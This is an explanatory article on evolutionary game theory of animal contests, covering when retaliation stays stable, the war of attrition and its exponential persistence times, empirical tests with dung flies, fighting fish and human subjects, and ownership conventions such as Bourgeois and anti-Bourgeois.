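Real populations may always contain some Mice because, as Maynard Smith and Price pointed out, young, old, sick and injured animals will flee whatever genes they carry. If such animals make up more than 7% of opponents, probing is always worthwhile, and the probers put healthy animals that no longer fight back at a disadvantage. Animals that cannot defend themselves may therefore help preserve retaliation in the rest.

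### Which attacks preserve retaliation

Readiness to retaliate lasts only if animals are attacked often enough, and it also matters who attacks them. In the table, a Retaliator scores 37.6 more than a Mouse against a Bully, because the Bully backs down. Against a Prober-Retaliator, it scores 5.9 more than a Mouse. Against a Hawk, it scores 41.8 less, because the Hawk fights on until one of them is injured.

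Attacks by Hawks therefore select against retaliation. A population of Retaliators needs opponents that probe and then stop when they meet resistance.

How many such opponents Retaliators need depends on whether staying ready to fight lowers their payoff. Suppose that staying alert and keeping weapons in working order takes half a point per contest from a Retaliator. This breaks the tie between Retaliator and Mouse in Mouse's favor, and Retaliators then do as well as Mice only if at least one opponent in 75 is a Bully, or about one in 12 is a Prober-Retaliator. A single Hawk cancels the effect of about seven Prober-Retaliators. These figures are illustrative, since the half-point loss is invented and the payoffs come from one set of parameters, but they show that a small loss can undo retaliation where attacks are very rare.

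Maynard Smith and Price recognized part of this problem. They wrote that conflict could not remain wholly symbolic, because without physical aggression or some other penalty, nothing would remove mutants that ignored the symbols. But tests need not be very dangerous. Cats could easily kill each other with their teeth and claws, and the paper suggested that they avoid this by having many levels of fighting and probing only one small step at a time, so that a fight reaches the most dangerous level only after repeated escalation.

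### Later corrections

The 1973 analysis compared one strategy at a time with a population made up almost entirely of another. Later authors used replicator dynamics to track the shares of all the strategies together. Schuster and colleagues found that a population of Retaliators is stable but not asymptotically stable, so after a small disturbance it stays close to its original mix of strategies but doesn't necessarily return to it. Random fluctuations can increase the share of Mice past a critical density. Other strategies can then invade, and a cycle leading back to Retaliator may begin. Their Prober-Retaliator differs from the one in the simulation because it retreats when the opponent escalates, but the drift between Mouse and Retaliator doesn't depend on this difference.

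They also found a case in which the problem disappears. If the prize is worth less than the time wasted in a long display, the population settles into a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators and returns to it after any disturbance. In their numerical example, the prize is worth 4, the wasted time subtracts 6 from the two animals' combined payoff, and an injury subtracts 10 from the injured animal's payoff. Two Retaliators average −1 each, so a Bully does better against a Retaliator by giving up and getting 0. Bullies and Retaliators have equal average payoffs when two-thirds of the animals are Retaliators. Mice cannot become more common through drift here, because there are always Bullies to take prizes from them.

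The mathematician Christopher Zeeman found a more serious difficulty, which he reported in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*. Retaliator is the best strategy in the game with Hawk, Mouse, Bully and Retaliator, but it attracts the population only weakly because the game is unstable, meaning that tiny changes in the payoffs can alter the course of evolution. For example, any small cost or benefit breaks an exact tie in payoffs. When Zeeman adjusted the game to remove this fragility, Retaliator became a proper attractor, a state to which the population returns after a small disturbance. But a second attractor also appeared, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which Zeeman thought might bear on the evolution of pecking orders.

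The original table already contains such a mixture. If about 58% of animals play Hawk and 42% play Bully, both strategies average 20.4. A rare Mouse averages 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. Mouse falls short by less than one point, which could be due to chance variation in the 2,000 simulated contests. Still, this violent mixture fits the formal definition of an ESS better than Retaliator does. Maynard Smith and Price were looking for a single strategy that is stable when nearly every animal plays it, so they checked one column at a time and could not have found the mixture that way.

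The simpler game of Hawk, Dove and Retaliator has the same kind of history dependence. With V = 40 and C = 100, its payoffs are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | −30 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Retaliator | −30 | 20 | 20 |

In a population with 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, both types average 12. A rare Retaliator averages 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 20 = 0, so it dies out. But a population of mostly Retaliators keeps Hawks out until the share of Doves exceeds C/(V + C), or about 71%. James Holland Jones (2008), in notes titled *Evolutionary Game Theory*, traced this game from two starting points, and one population ended as a mixture of Hawks and Doves and the other as a mixture of Retaliators and Doves.

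The 1973 paper's main purpose was to show that selection among individuals can maintain limited fighting, and it did. It did not show that selection will produce limited fighting from any starting point. A population of Hawks and Doves can stay that way because a few Retaliators would meet too many Hawks to spread.

### Mistakes as a source of tests

Reinhard Selten approached the problem through the definition of stability. A game often has no formal ESS when some decisions never come up, such as how to answer an attack in a population of Retaliators. For such games, Hamblin and Hurd, in *Genetic Algorithms and non ESS solutions to game theory models*, recommend looking for stable sets of strategies instead. The mixtures of Retaliators and a few Mice do not quite form such a set, because drift can carry the population past the 7% limit.

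Selten (1983), in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games*, assumed that animals occasionally make mistakes. Every possible move then sometimes occurs, so selection acts on how animals respond to it. Selten found the ESS of the game with mistakes and took its limit as the chance of a mistake approaches zero. He called the result a limit ESS and applied the concept to a model of contests over many periods with both ritual and escalated fights. Some biological games with an intuitively plausible solution have a limit ESS but no ESS under the ordinary definition.

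But mistakes don't necessarily favor retaliation. Suppose one Retaliator attacks another by accident under the rules of the 1973 simulation. The second strikes back, the first does the same, and they fight until one is injured. Ignoring scratches and time, each can expect to lose about 20 points, whereas an animal that fled the accidental attack would lose only its chance of the prize. Between two Prober-Retaliators, the same accident usually leads to only one exchange of blows, because the attacker returns to display as soon as the other strikes back.

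## The war of attrition

Two Retaliators that never escalate still have to settle which of them gets the prize. The models so far gave each an even chance of winning and deducted nothing from their payoffs for the display. Maynard Smith saw this as a gap in the 1973 argument, which assumed that two animals could settle a dispute by harmless means. His 1974 paper examines how they might do so when neither can injure the other and the display reveals little or nothing about who would win a real fight.

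In the war of attrition, the animal that persists longer wins. The display stops as soon as one animal leaves, so both lose the same amount of time and energy. Persistence can be measured by the loss an animal will accept, in the same units as V. If one animal will accept a loss of x and its rival will accept more, the first ends with −x and the rival with V − x.

### Why no fixed persistence is stable

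Suppose the prize is worth 40 and every animal persists until it has spent 10. Ties go either way at random, so each animal averages 20 − 10 = 10. A mutant that holds out very slightly longer wins every contest and gains 40 − 10 = 30. Its descendants spread, and the typical contest gets longer.

This cannot go on forever, because animals lose on average by competing once they routinely spend more than 20, half the value of the prize. If they all persist to 25, they average −5, and a mutant that leaves at once does better with 0. But a population in which everyone leaves at once is also unstable, since a mutant that waits a moment wins every prize and spends almost nothing.

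### The stable distribution

If there is an ESS, then, it must be a mixture of persistence times. Let p(x) be the probability density of the cost x at which an animal gives up, and let G(x) be the probability that it persists beyond x. An animal that is prepared to spend m can expect

E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (V − x) p(x) dx − m G(m).

The integral covers rivals that give up before m, and the last term covers rivals that outlast it.

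In a stable mixture, every persistence time in use must earn the same, because selection would otherwise favor the better ones. So E(m) cannot change with m, and its derivative must be zero:

(V − m) p(m) − G(m) + m p(m) = V p(m) − G(m) = 0.

This gives p(m) = G(m)/V. Since p is the rate at which G falls, G always falls in proportion to its own size. It starts at 1, so G(x) = exp(−x/V), and therefore

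p(x) = (1/V) exp(−x/V).

This is the exponential distribution. In the example, about 22% of animals give up before they have spent 10, half give up before 28, and 37% are prepared to spend more than the prize is worth.

Every persistence time does equally well against this mixture, so stability depends on the second condition for an ESS. Maynard Smith checked it against a mutant that always persists to m. A resident that meets the mutant averages 2V exp(−m/V) − V, while two mutants average V/2 − m. The resident's advantage is

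2V exp(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m.

The residents' advantage over a mutant that always plays m is smallest when m = V ln 2, where it is still about 0.19V. In the example, the advantage is at least 7.7 for any m.

A mutant might also vary its persistence. If H(x) is the probability that it persists beyond x, similar algebra gives the resident's advantage as ∫₀^∞ [G(x) − H(x)]² dx, which is positive unless the two distributions are the same.

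### Where the prize goes

An animal that gives up immediately gains nothing and spends nothing, so E(0) = 0. Every other persistence time must have the same expected net gain, so contestants gain nothing on average. In the example, each animal wins half its contests, worth an average of 20 per contest, and spends an average of 20 per contest. Together, the two spend an average of 40, the full value of the prize. In about one contest in seven, even the winner spends more than the prize is worth.

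Maynard Smith explained why animals that compete for food this way would not burn all of it in disputes and starve. V is the advantage of winning over losing, which here is the energy the loser must use to find another meal, not all the energy in the food. Suppose a meal contains 100 units of energy and finding another takes 40. After an average contest, the winner is left with 100 − 20 = 80 and the loser, once it has found its own meal, with 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. They average 60, so the animals survive, but each would also have had 60 by leaving the disputed meal and searching for another.

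A group would do best if its members persisted for a very short random period, just long enough to pick a winner. If all the animals in the example cut their persistence to a hundredth, each would gain 19.8 on average instead of 0. But a mutant that persisted ten times as long as its neighbors would then win nearly every contest while losing very little, so selection among individuals would bring back long contests.

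These costs also affect the earlier models. If Doves settle their disputes by a war of attrition, two Doves average 0 rather than 20. With V = 40 and C = 100, the stable share of Hawks then rises from 40% to 57%, and both sides escalate in 33% of contests instead of 16%. Retaliators still keep out Hawks at these values. If C is only 30, they no longer do, because prolonged displays between Retaliators reduce their average payoff to 0, less than the 5 that a Hawk earns against them.

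### Why persistence needs no commitment

In the stable population, an animal that has displayed for an hour over a small prize loses nothing on average by continuing. Suppose both animals have already spent x. The chance that the rival gives up while each spends a further small amount dx is p(x)dx/G(x), which equals dx/V. Since the prize is worth V, the expected gain from continuing is dx, the same as the amount spent. With a prize of 40, an animal that spends one more unit has about a 1 in 40 chance that its rival will leave.

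Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004) states the same rule for any two players: the cost of waiting must equal the prize multiplied by the rival's rate of quitting. In the symmetric game this rate never changes, so an animal that has spent 30 has the same prospects as one that has just arrived. It cannot recover what it has spent by staying or leaving, so, as The Incidental Economist's *War of Attrition* explains, the players do not keep fighting to recover their losses.

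In the war of attrition, leaving and staying have the same expected payoff at every moment, so persistence is subgame perfect in Selten's sense. An animal therefore needs no commitment to persist, unlike a Hawk or Retaliator that is fighting a Hawk in an escalated contest. This means a long war of attrition is not evidence that either animal is a committed type.

Because of this same indifference, an individual gains nothing by following the exponential distribution itself. Selection maintains the distribution across the population by favoring animals that leave earlier when others persist too long, and animals that stay longer when others leave too soon.

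Levin also describes equilibria in which one player leaves immediately and the other would never leave. These equilibria waste nothing, and they too need no commitment, because staying is worthwhile for a player whose rival is always about to leave. But the players need some way to tell who should leave, such as who arrived first.

### Limits on persistence

Real contests cannot last indefinitely, because night falls or the female flies off. D. T. Bishop and Chris Cannings generalized the game in 1978. *A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy theory* reports that they found a unique ESS for a general form of payoffs, again a random choice of persistence, and that they also obtained results for contests with an upper limit.

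If two animals that both reach the limit s have equal chances of getting the prize, an animal close to the limit does better to hold on than to give up just before it. That even chance is worth V/2, so no animal gives up between s − V/2 and s. Before that, animals drop out at the usual exponential rate.

With a prize of 40 and a limit of 30, animals drop out only while the cost is below 10, and 78% are prepared to stay to the end. Their average payoff is still 0. If the limit is below 20, all of them stay to the end and their average payoff is positive. With a limit of 15, for example, it is 20 − 15 = 5. A short deadline can therefore make contestants better off, even though it makes them all persist as long as possible.

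### Unequal contestants

Maynard Smith's contestants value the prize equally. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) call the zero payoff a rather unsatisfactory feature of the model and point out that it disappears if contestants differ in how much they value the prize and each knows only its own value. An animal for which the prize is worth more then persists longer. If the cost is one unit per unit of time, the stopping time T(v) for an animal that values the prize at v satisfies

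T′(v) = v f(v)/[1 − F(v)],

where f is the density of values in the population and F(v) is the share of animals with values below v.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 80, so the average is still 40. An animal that values the prize at 20 gives up after spending 3, one at 40 after about 15, and one at 60 after about 51. The animal that values the prize more always wins. On average, the winner values the prize at 53 and the two contestants together spend about 27, half of what the prize is worth to the winner.

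When both contestants know that they value the prize differently, and both randomize when they quit, the one that values it less is more likely to win. Each is willing to randomize only if its rival quits at a rate that makes waiting just worthwhile. A smaller chance of winning is enough to keep the animal with more to gain waiting, so its rival must quit more slowly. In Levin's example, one player values the prize at 5 and the other at 10, and the player with the lower value wins two-thirds of the time. Levin suggests that an equilibrium in which that player drops out immediately might be more realistic.

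In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein consider animals that differ in the value of the prize, V, and in the rate at which they pay costs, K. Earlier work had allowed two stable rules, in which the animal with the higher V/K fights and the other retreats, or the reverse. But if the retreating animal always leaves at once, its opponent never shows how long it would have persisted, and the outcome depends on this hidden reserve. Parker and Rubenstein conclude that only the rule in which the animal with the higher V/K fights and the other retreats is evolutionarily stable. Rare mistakes about which animal has the higher V/K hardly change this rule.

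Hammerstein and Parker (1981), in *The asymmetric war of attrition*, a working paper that preceded their better-known 1982 article, developed the theory of asymmetric contests in which animals can mistake their roles. Such mistakes matter little, as an example shows. Suppose an animal values the prize at 40 and thinks it is the weaker party, and there is a 5% chance that its rival also thinks itself weaker. The animal has some reason to wait in case the rival leaves first, but it should give up before its losses from waiting reach about 2. Long contests occur only when both animals think they have the advantage.

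Economists reach a similar result by adding a small chance that a player will never quit. Levin shows that this leaves a unique equilibrium. If one contestant values the prize at 40 and the other at 80, and each has a 1% chance of being a player who never quits, his formula implies that the contestant with the lower value quits immediately 90% of the time. Immediate exit becomes more likely as players who never quit become rarer. Even if the values are 40 and 44, the contestant with the lower value quits immediately in about 70% of contests when the chance is one in a million. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, finds that the side that seems weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, and that a very distant time limit has the same effect as a few players who never quit.

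Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) show in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that the mixed equilibrium disappears if the payoffs from staying fluctuate at random and the players get different payoffs from leaving, however small the fluctuations and the difference. The exponential distribution is therefore a prediction about closely matched animals that cannot tell which of them has the advantage.

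### Dung flies

Parker's study of dung flies was the most thorough early test. Males wait for females around fresh cattle droppings, and the last male to mate with a female fertilizes 80% of the eggs she has yet to lay. A male therefore guards his partner until she has finished laying. When another male attacks, the attacker usually gives up after about a second, but if he touches the female, the two males struggle for her.

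Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, first had to solve a problem of observation. A contest ends when the less persistent animal leaves, so an observer never learns how long the winner would have stayed. The chance that both animals persist beyond x is exp(−x/V) squared, and the costs at which contests actually end should follow

(2/V) exp(−2x/V).

This is also exponential, but its average is V/2 instead of V.

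They timed 69 struggles, which lasted 28.2 seconds on average. To estimate how many eggs a male forgoes by struggling, they used the average gain of 0.23 eggs per minute around a dropping and assumed that struggling uses energy 5 to 100 times as fast as searching. The pooled durations fitted an exponential distribution. The model implied a prize worth between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs, which overlapped with their direct estimates. This overlap is weak support for the model because the assumed rate of energy use varied twentyfold.

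The agreement broke down when they separated the struggles by outcome. The male already holding the female won 52 of them and the attacker only 17, whereas equal contestants should each win about half. Struggles the holder won were mostly short, averaging 15.3 seconds excluding one outlier. Those the attacker won while the female was laying averaged 37.9 seconds and did not follow an exponential distribution. The holder also had more to gain at that stage, about 12 to 15 eggs compared with 3 to 9 for the attacker.

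Parker and Thompson concluded that the flies probably gathered information about each other's strength as they struggled. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker later found in *Dung fly struggles* that the attacker was almost always the larger male, which also suggests that small males leave before a struggle begins.

Grafen objected to how researchers had measured costs and benefits in such tests. In the war of attrition, the cost of another second is how much it reduces the number of offspring an animal can expect if it eventually loses. The benefit of winning is the difference between the number of offspring a winner and a loser can expect after a contest of that length. Grafen listed the dung fly study among those apparently done without knowledge of these definitions, though he admitted that the correct quantities are very difficult to measure. His objection undermines the comparison of egg values,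 but not the evidence that the contestants were unequal, because holders won three-quarters of the struggles and that result doesn't depend on how costs are measured.

The shape of the distribution is also a weaker test than it seems. Norman, Taylor and Robertson (1977), in *Stable Equilibrium Strategies and Penalty Functions in a Game of Attrition*, allowed the cost q(x) of displaying for a time x to rise unevenly. Animals should then choose how much to spend from the same exponential distribution, but their display times follow

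p(x) = (1/V) q′(x) exp(−q(x)/V).

The war of attrition can fit almost any smooth distribution of contest times if the cost function is chosen to match. For example, the contest times of three mated male cowbirds clustered around a typical length, while those of a young unmated male were roughly exponentially distributed. Norman and colleagues suggested that mated and unmated males have different amounts to lose. That may be right, but without an independent measurement of costs, neither pattern could have been evidence against the model.

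### Fighting fish and fig wasps

Maynard Smith also predicted that an animal should display at a constant intensity until it leaves, since it gains nothing by revealing when it will give up. This prediction doesn't depend on the exact distribution. The best evidence he knew of was M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, whose males spread their fins and gill covers at each other. Contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser showed no consistent differences in behavior until near the end. Maynard Smith admitted that the model did not explain why the fish use so many different displays.

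The displays are physically demanding. Alton (2013) cites measurements showing that the fish take up oxygen faster during and after aggressive encounters, and notes a hypothesis that flaring the gill covers makes it harder to breathe. But not every test has supported the prediction of constant intensity. In laboratory pairings, the males that became subordinate had displayed less than their opponents even before either was dominant.

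In some animals, each contestant seems to have its own limit and to ignore its rival's condition, as the model assumes. Moore (2008) describes male fig wasps of the genus *Sycoscapter* that did not assess each other before or during fights over mates. A fight continued until the loser had used a certain amount of energy. Larger males had higher limits, however, so persistence depended on fighting ability, not chance alone.

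### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of measuring costs because the experimenter sets them. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 participants in Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points. In the main version, both players paid for every second that an on-screen clock ran, and the first to stop it lost. Each player knew their own cost per second but only the range of the opponent's possible costs.

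As the theory predicts, players with higher costs gave up sooner, but people persisted for less time than predicted. In the sessions where costs ranged from 2.2 to 4.4 points per second, their limits were about 18% below the prediction, and the two players together spent about 21% less than predicted. Cooperation between regular partners does not seem to be the reason, since people who got a new opponent every round behaved similarly. Behavior also did not change significantly with practice. Risk aversion would shorten contests too, but when players with the same payoffs chose their limits in advance instead of watching the clock, their limits were only about 8% below the prediction, and the difference was not statistically significant. Watching the costs mount up seems to make people stop early.

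Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found much closer agreement with theory. Nearly 200 students played 3,800 contests, acting as firms in a market too small for two firms. A firm earned 100 points per second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone, minus a private cost, usually more than 100. Either firm could leave at any time, and the round had a 1% chance of ending each second.

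In the second half of each session, the firm with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the firm with the lower cost in 18%. The rest ended by chance. When the costs were very different, the higher-cost firm left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. As the theory predicts, contests also ended sooner in sessions where a rival was more likely to have costs so low that it would never want to leave.

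People follow the theory less closely when it predicts that one player will give way immediately. Oprea and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players knew each other's costs and one of them had to give way for the benefit of the others. The player predicted to give way did so only 41% of the time. Differences that both sides can see may therefore end contests between people less reliably than models of unequal contestants predict.

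van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, in *Fight or Flight*, put the option of attack back into the game. Their players could wait, flee or fight, and each knew only their own strength. A player whose opponent fled without a battle earned a bonus on top of the prize. When this bonus is of intermediate size, weaker players should flee before the others are ready to fight, so allowing time to pass reduces the number of battles. The experiment supported the main predictions, but some participants attacked when another choice would have served them better.

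## Ownership as a way to settle contests

Two animals in a war of attrition would waste nothing if one always left at once, but they need a way to settle which one leaves, as two people might by tossing a coin. In the last part of his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith showed that selection can produce the equivalent of a coin toss if the animals can see some difference between them, such as which arrived first.

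A difference between contestants is an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither fighting ability nor the value of the prize. Biologists have studied ownership more than any other example, but they still disagree about whether animals ever respect it purely as a convention.

### How a label can settle a contest

Suppose that in every contest one animal sees label A and the other sees label B, and each animal sees both labels equally often. An animal that sees A is prepared to spend M, which is more than the prize's value, V, and an animal that sees B leaves immediately. Animals that follow this rule win half their contests and spend nothing, so their average payoff is V/2.

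A mutant that ignores the label and always persists to m gets V in half its contests, because its rival sees B and leaves. In the other half, the rival holds on until M. If m is less than M, the mutant loses these contests and spends m, so it averages (V − m)/2 across all contests. If m is greater than M, it wins them but spends M, so it averages V − M/2. Both averages are below V/2, since m is positive and M is greater than V. With V = 40 and M = 50, residents average 20, while a mutant that persists to 10 and one that outlasts every resident both average 15.

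A visible label also makes the exponential distribution of persistence times unstable. In a population that follows this distribution and ignores the label, every strategy averages 0, so a few mutants that use the label do no worse than the residents. The mutants spread because they average 20 against each other, while a resident averages V exp(−M/V), or about 11.5, against a mutant. The reverse rule, in which B stays and A leaves, is just as stable, and whichever rule is established first will last.

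Maynard Smith gave two possible examples. When two juvenile jumping spiders meet, the first to see the other advances and the other retreats at once. The second comes from the primatologist Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons, whose males may fight over females. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male joined them, he avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the experiment with another female and the males' roles reversed, and again the first arrival kept her. Because each male won once, a difference in strength can't explain the results. But a female may be worth more to a male that has already bonded with her, in which case ownership is not just an arbitrary cue for settling the contest.

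### Bourgeois

The same idea works when fighting is dangerous. Bourgeois is a strategy for the Hawk-Dove game that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Anti-Bourgeois does the reverse. If every animal is owner in half its contests and intruder in the other half, then with V = 40 and C = 100 the average payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois | Against anti-Bourgeois |
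|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Bourgeois | −15 | 30 | 20 | −5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | −15 | 30 | −5 | 20 |

Hawks, Doves and anti-Bourgeois mutants cannot invade a population of Bourgeois, because each averages less than the 20 that a Bourgeois gets. A Bourgeois gets 40 as owner and nothing as intruder, when it leaves unharmed. A Hawk also gets 40 as owner, but as intruder it has to fight, which brings −30, so it averages 5. A Dove gets 20 as owner, because it and the intruder both display, and nothing as intruder, so it averages 10. An anti-Bourgeois mutant gets 20 as owner and −30 as intruder, so it averages −5.

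Bourgeois can also replace the mixture of 40% Hawk and 60% Dove that is stable when animals ignore ownership. Bourgeois, like every other strategy, averages 12 against that mixture. Against Bourgeois, an animal that plays Hawk 40% of the time averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, while Bourgeois averages 20. The average payoff therefore rises from 12 to 20, and injuries disappear. Bourgeois resists invasion only if an injury costs more than the prize is worth. If the injury cost C falls to 30, a Hawk averages 22.5 against Bourgeois, more than the 20 that Bourgeois averages against itself, so Hawks invade.

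Bourgeois players never fight each other, but every owner would fight if an intruder attacked. In this game, an owner that stops playing Hawk immediately does worse, because an intruder playing Dove will display against it and win half the time, so the owner averages 20 instead of 40. But if intruders in nature leave as soon as they see that a site has an owner, peaceful and aggressive owners do equally well, and readiness to fight can be lost through drift, as it is among Retaliators.

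### Why only pure strategies are stable

In 1980 Selten proved a general result about games of this kind. If the two contestants always have different roles and both can tell which is which, an ESS must assign each role one definite action, with no randomness.

The proof uses the second condition for an ESS. Suppose a resident strategy randomizes as owner, for instance by playing Hawk 40% of the time. The options it uses must have equal payoffs, because otherwise selection would favor the better one. A mutant that always plays Hawk as owner but behaves like a resident as intruder therefore does as well as residents against residents. The resident strategy is then stable only if residents do better against the mutant than mutants do against each other. But owners meet only intruders, and the mutant and the resident behave identically as intruders. Residents therefore do no better against the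 mutant than mutants do, so the resident strategy is not stable.

In the running example, suppose that residents play Hawk 40% of the time in both roles, and that a mutant always plays Hawk as owner but matches the residents as intruder. Against a mutant opponent, residents and mutants both average 12 as owners and 0.4 × (−30) = −12 as intruders. Both therefore average 0 overall, so selection doesn't remove the mutant. If drift makes such mutants common, intruders do better by always playing Dove, and the population moves toward Bourgeois.

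Owners, like the buyers in the two-population game, never meet each other in a contest, so an excess of aggressive owners doesn't reduce an owner's payoff from aggression.

Selten's result holds only when roles are never in doubt and payoffs depend only on what the opponent does. It then rules out a population in which intruders only sometimes challenge owners, a pattern naturalists often see.

### The problem of anti-Bourgeois

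The table is symmetrical between Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois. In a population of anti-Bourgeois, owners hand over their property to any intruder, so nobody is injured and everyone averages 20, while a Bourgeois mutant averages −5. If a population contains only these two strategies, the one that starts with more than half the animals takes over, so the model gives no reason to expect respect for ownership more often than its opposite.

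In nature, though, owners usually win. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat, a social spider and captive goldeye fish, and they noted that the spider case was disputed. They argued that nobody should take game-theoretical models of contests seriously unless they could explain why systematic retreat by residents is so rare.

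One proposed explanation for why anti-Bourgeois is so rare is that animals make mistakes about who owns what, for example when the owner has left for a while. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) studied a population in which intruders sometimes believe they are owners. This confusion made Bourgeois stable under a wider range of conditions, in both single and repeated contests. Earlier models of repeated contests had needed to assume that owners were more likely to win fights. But mistakes did not seem to fully explain the rarity of anti-Bourgeois.

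### A model with deaths and vacancies

Kokko and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that V and C are fixed. If intruders often attack, a territory is worth less because its owner will soon lose it. If many intruders die fighting, the survivors have less competition for territories that become vacant. *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) argues that the classic model also ignores the ratio of owners to intruders, which can lead to false predictions.

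In the model by Kokko and colleagues, a population consists of territory owners, who breed, and homeless rivals, called floaters, who don't. Time is measured so that an owner produces one offspring per unit. Every offspring starts life as a floater. Four numbers are fixed for each species:

- μT is the rate at which owners die from causes other than fighting.
- μF is the same rate for floaters.
- ν is the number of occupied territories that a floater inspects per unit of time.
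- δ is the probability that the loser of a fight dies.

Owners fight for their territories with probability x, and floaters challenge them with probability y. If only one of the two is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If both are willing, each has an equal chance of winning. If neither is, the territory goes to one of them at random. When an owner dies from causes other than fighting, the nearest floater moves in.

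The number of floaters per territory then depends on how everyone behaves. Births must balance deaths, which gives

n = (1 − μT)/(μF + νδxy).

More fighting means fewer floaters. Each floater finds vacancies at the rate v = μT/n, so the remaining floaters find them faster.

If owners always defend, a floater should challenge them only if μF/v is greater than δ, because only then does fighting lead to fewer deaths per territory gained than waiting. A fight gives a floater a 1/2 chance of a territory and a δ/2 chance of death, so floaters that fight suffer δ deaths for every territory they win. Floaters that wait suffer μF/v deaths for every vacancy they find.

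Suppose μT and μF are both 0.5, floaters inspect ten territories per unit of time, and half of all losers die. Fighting then leads to 0.5 deaths per territory gained. The danger of waiting depends on what the other floaters do:

| Share of encounters in which floaters challenge | Floaters per territory | Deaths per territory gained by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | Fight |
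| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 | Wait |

If no one challenges, there are many floaters, vacancies are hard to find, and a floater does better by fighting. If everyone challenges, so many floaters die that one that waits soon finds an empty territory. The stable rate of challenging in this example is 10%.

### Which outcomes are stable

Kokko and colleagues found four possible equilibria. Owners never mix their behavior in any of them, and a population in which neither side ever fights is never stable.

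With full respect for ownership, owners always defend and floaters never challenge. This is stable if μT is greater than 1/(1 + δ). An unchallenged owner produces 1/μT offspring on average, so it must produce fewer than 1 + δ offspring in its lifetime, a limit that is never more than two. When owners can expect more offspring than that, they live so long that vacancies are too rare for floaters to fully respect ownership.

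With partial respect, owners always defend and floaters challenge them with probability

y* = μF[1 − (1 + δ)μT]/(δ²νμT),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. Floaters challenge less often when fights are deadlier, when they come across more territories, and when more owners die of other causes.

With no respect for ownership, both sides always fight. This happens when fights are not very deadly, owners live long, and floaters have little to lose because they die quickly and find few territories (the desperado effect). In the example above, partial respect changes to no respect if the chance that a loser dies falls from 50% to 10%.

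The fourth equilibrium, anti-Bourgeois, is stable if fights are deadly and floaters live long and inspect many territories. Under these conditions, an owner that gives way loses little because it can soon take a territory from someone else. Anti-Bourgeois is also stable whenever full or partial respect is stable, so adding deaths and vacancies to the model does not eliminate it.

Respect for ownership usually evolves because of the likely starting point. Kokko and colleagues assumed that animals fought over every territory before any such respect existed. They followed evolution from there for 1,000 random sets of values, with μT, μF and δ between 0 and 1 and ν between 0 and 10. The population stayed without respect in 398 cases, reached full or partial respect in 592, and reached anti-Bourgeois in 10. In those 10 cases, owners died of causes other than fighting on average 44 times as fast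 as floaters.

Fighting has opposite effects on the two roles. As floaters fight more, waiting becomes the better option for each of them, which limits their aggression. But more fighting also reduces the number of floaters, so each territory is challenged less often and its owner gains more by defending it. If every animal fights at first, selection therefore tends to make floaters more cautious while owners remain aggressive.

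This also shows how partial respect can be stable despite Selten's theorem. Floaters in the model don't fight each other, but they compete for the same vacancies, so a floater's payoff depends on what other floaters do, contrary to an assumption of Selten's proof. Partial respect also explains why intruders approach owners, which they would have little reason to do if they always retreated.

The 1,000 cases are not a sample of real species, so 592 is not an estimate of how often respect evolves. The result also depends on the assumed starting point, because a population that began with timid owners and bold floaters could stay that way. But the assumption is reasonable, and the model produces respect for ownership without assuming that owners are stronger or value their territories more.

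Adding differences in strength changed the results surprisingly little. In one case with equal fighters, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters. When half the animals were born strong and always beat weak ones, the figure fell to 23%. Strong animals then made up 94% of owners but only 48% of floaters, so even a floater that knew nothing about its opponent would have expected to lose more often.

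### Infinite regress

An older argument against anti-Bourgeois is that it leads to an infinite regress. An intruder that takes over a territory becomes its owner, so it must hand the territory to the next intruder. If this keeps happening, animals spend their lives moving around and have no time to breed. Maynard Smith made this argument in words in 1982.

The mathematician Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and the biologist Tom Sherratt turned it into a model in 2014. After two animals meet over a resource, they meet again with a fixed probability w, and both taking over and giving up ownership reduce fitness. If w = 0.9, a pair meets ten times on average. Two anti-Bourgeois animals exchange the resource every time, while two Bourgeois animals never do. If each exchange reduces both animals' fitness by 2 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the anti-Bourgeois animals lose an average of 20 each.

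Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found that Bourgeois is the only stable convention if w and the cost of fighting are both high enough. Otherwise, anti-Bourgeois can persist despite the waste, because the first owner that refuses to leave has to fight an intruder that expects to win the resource.

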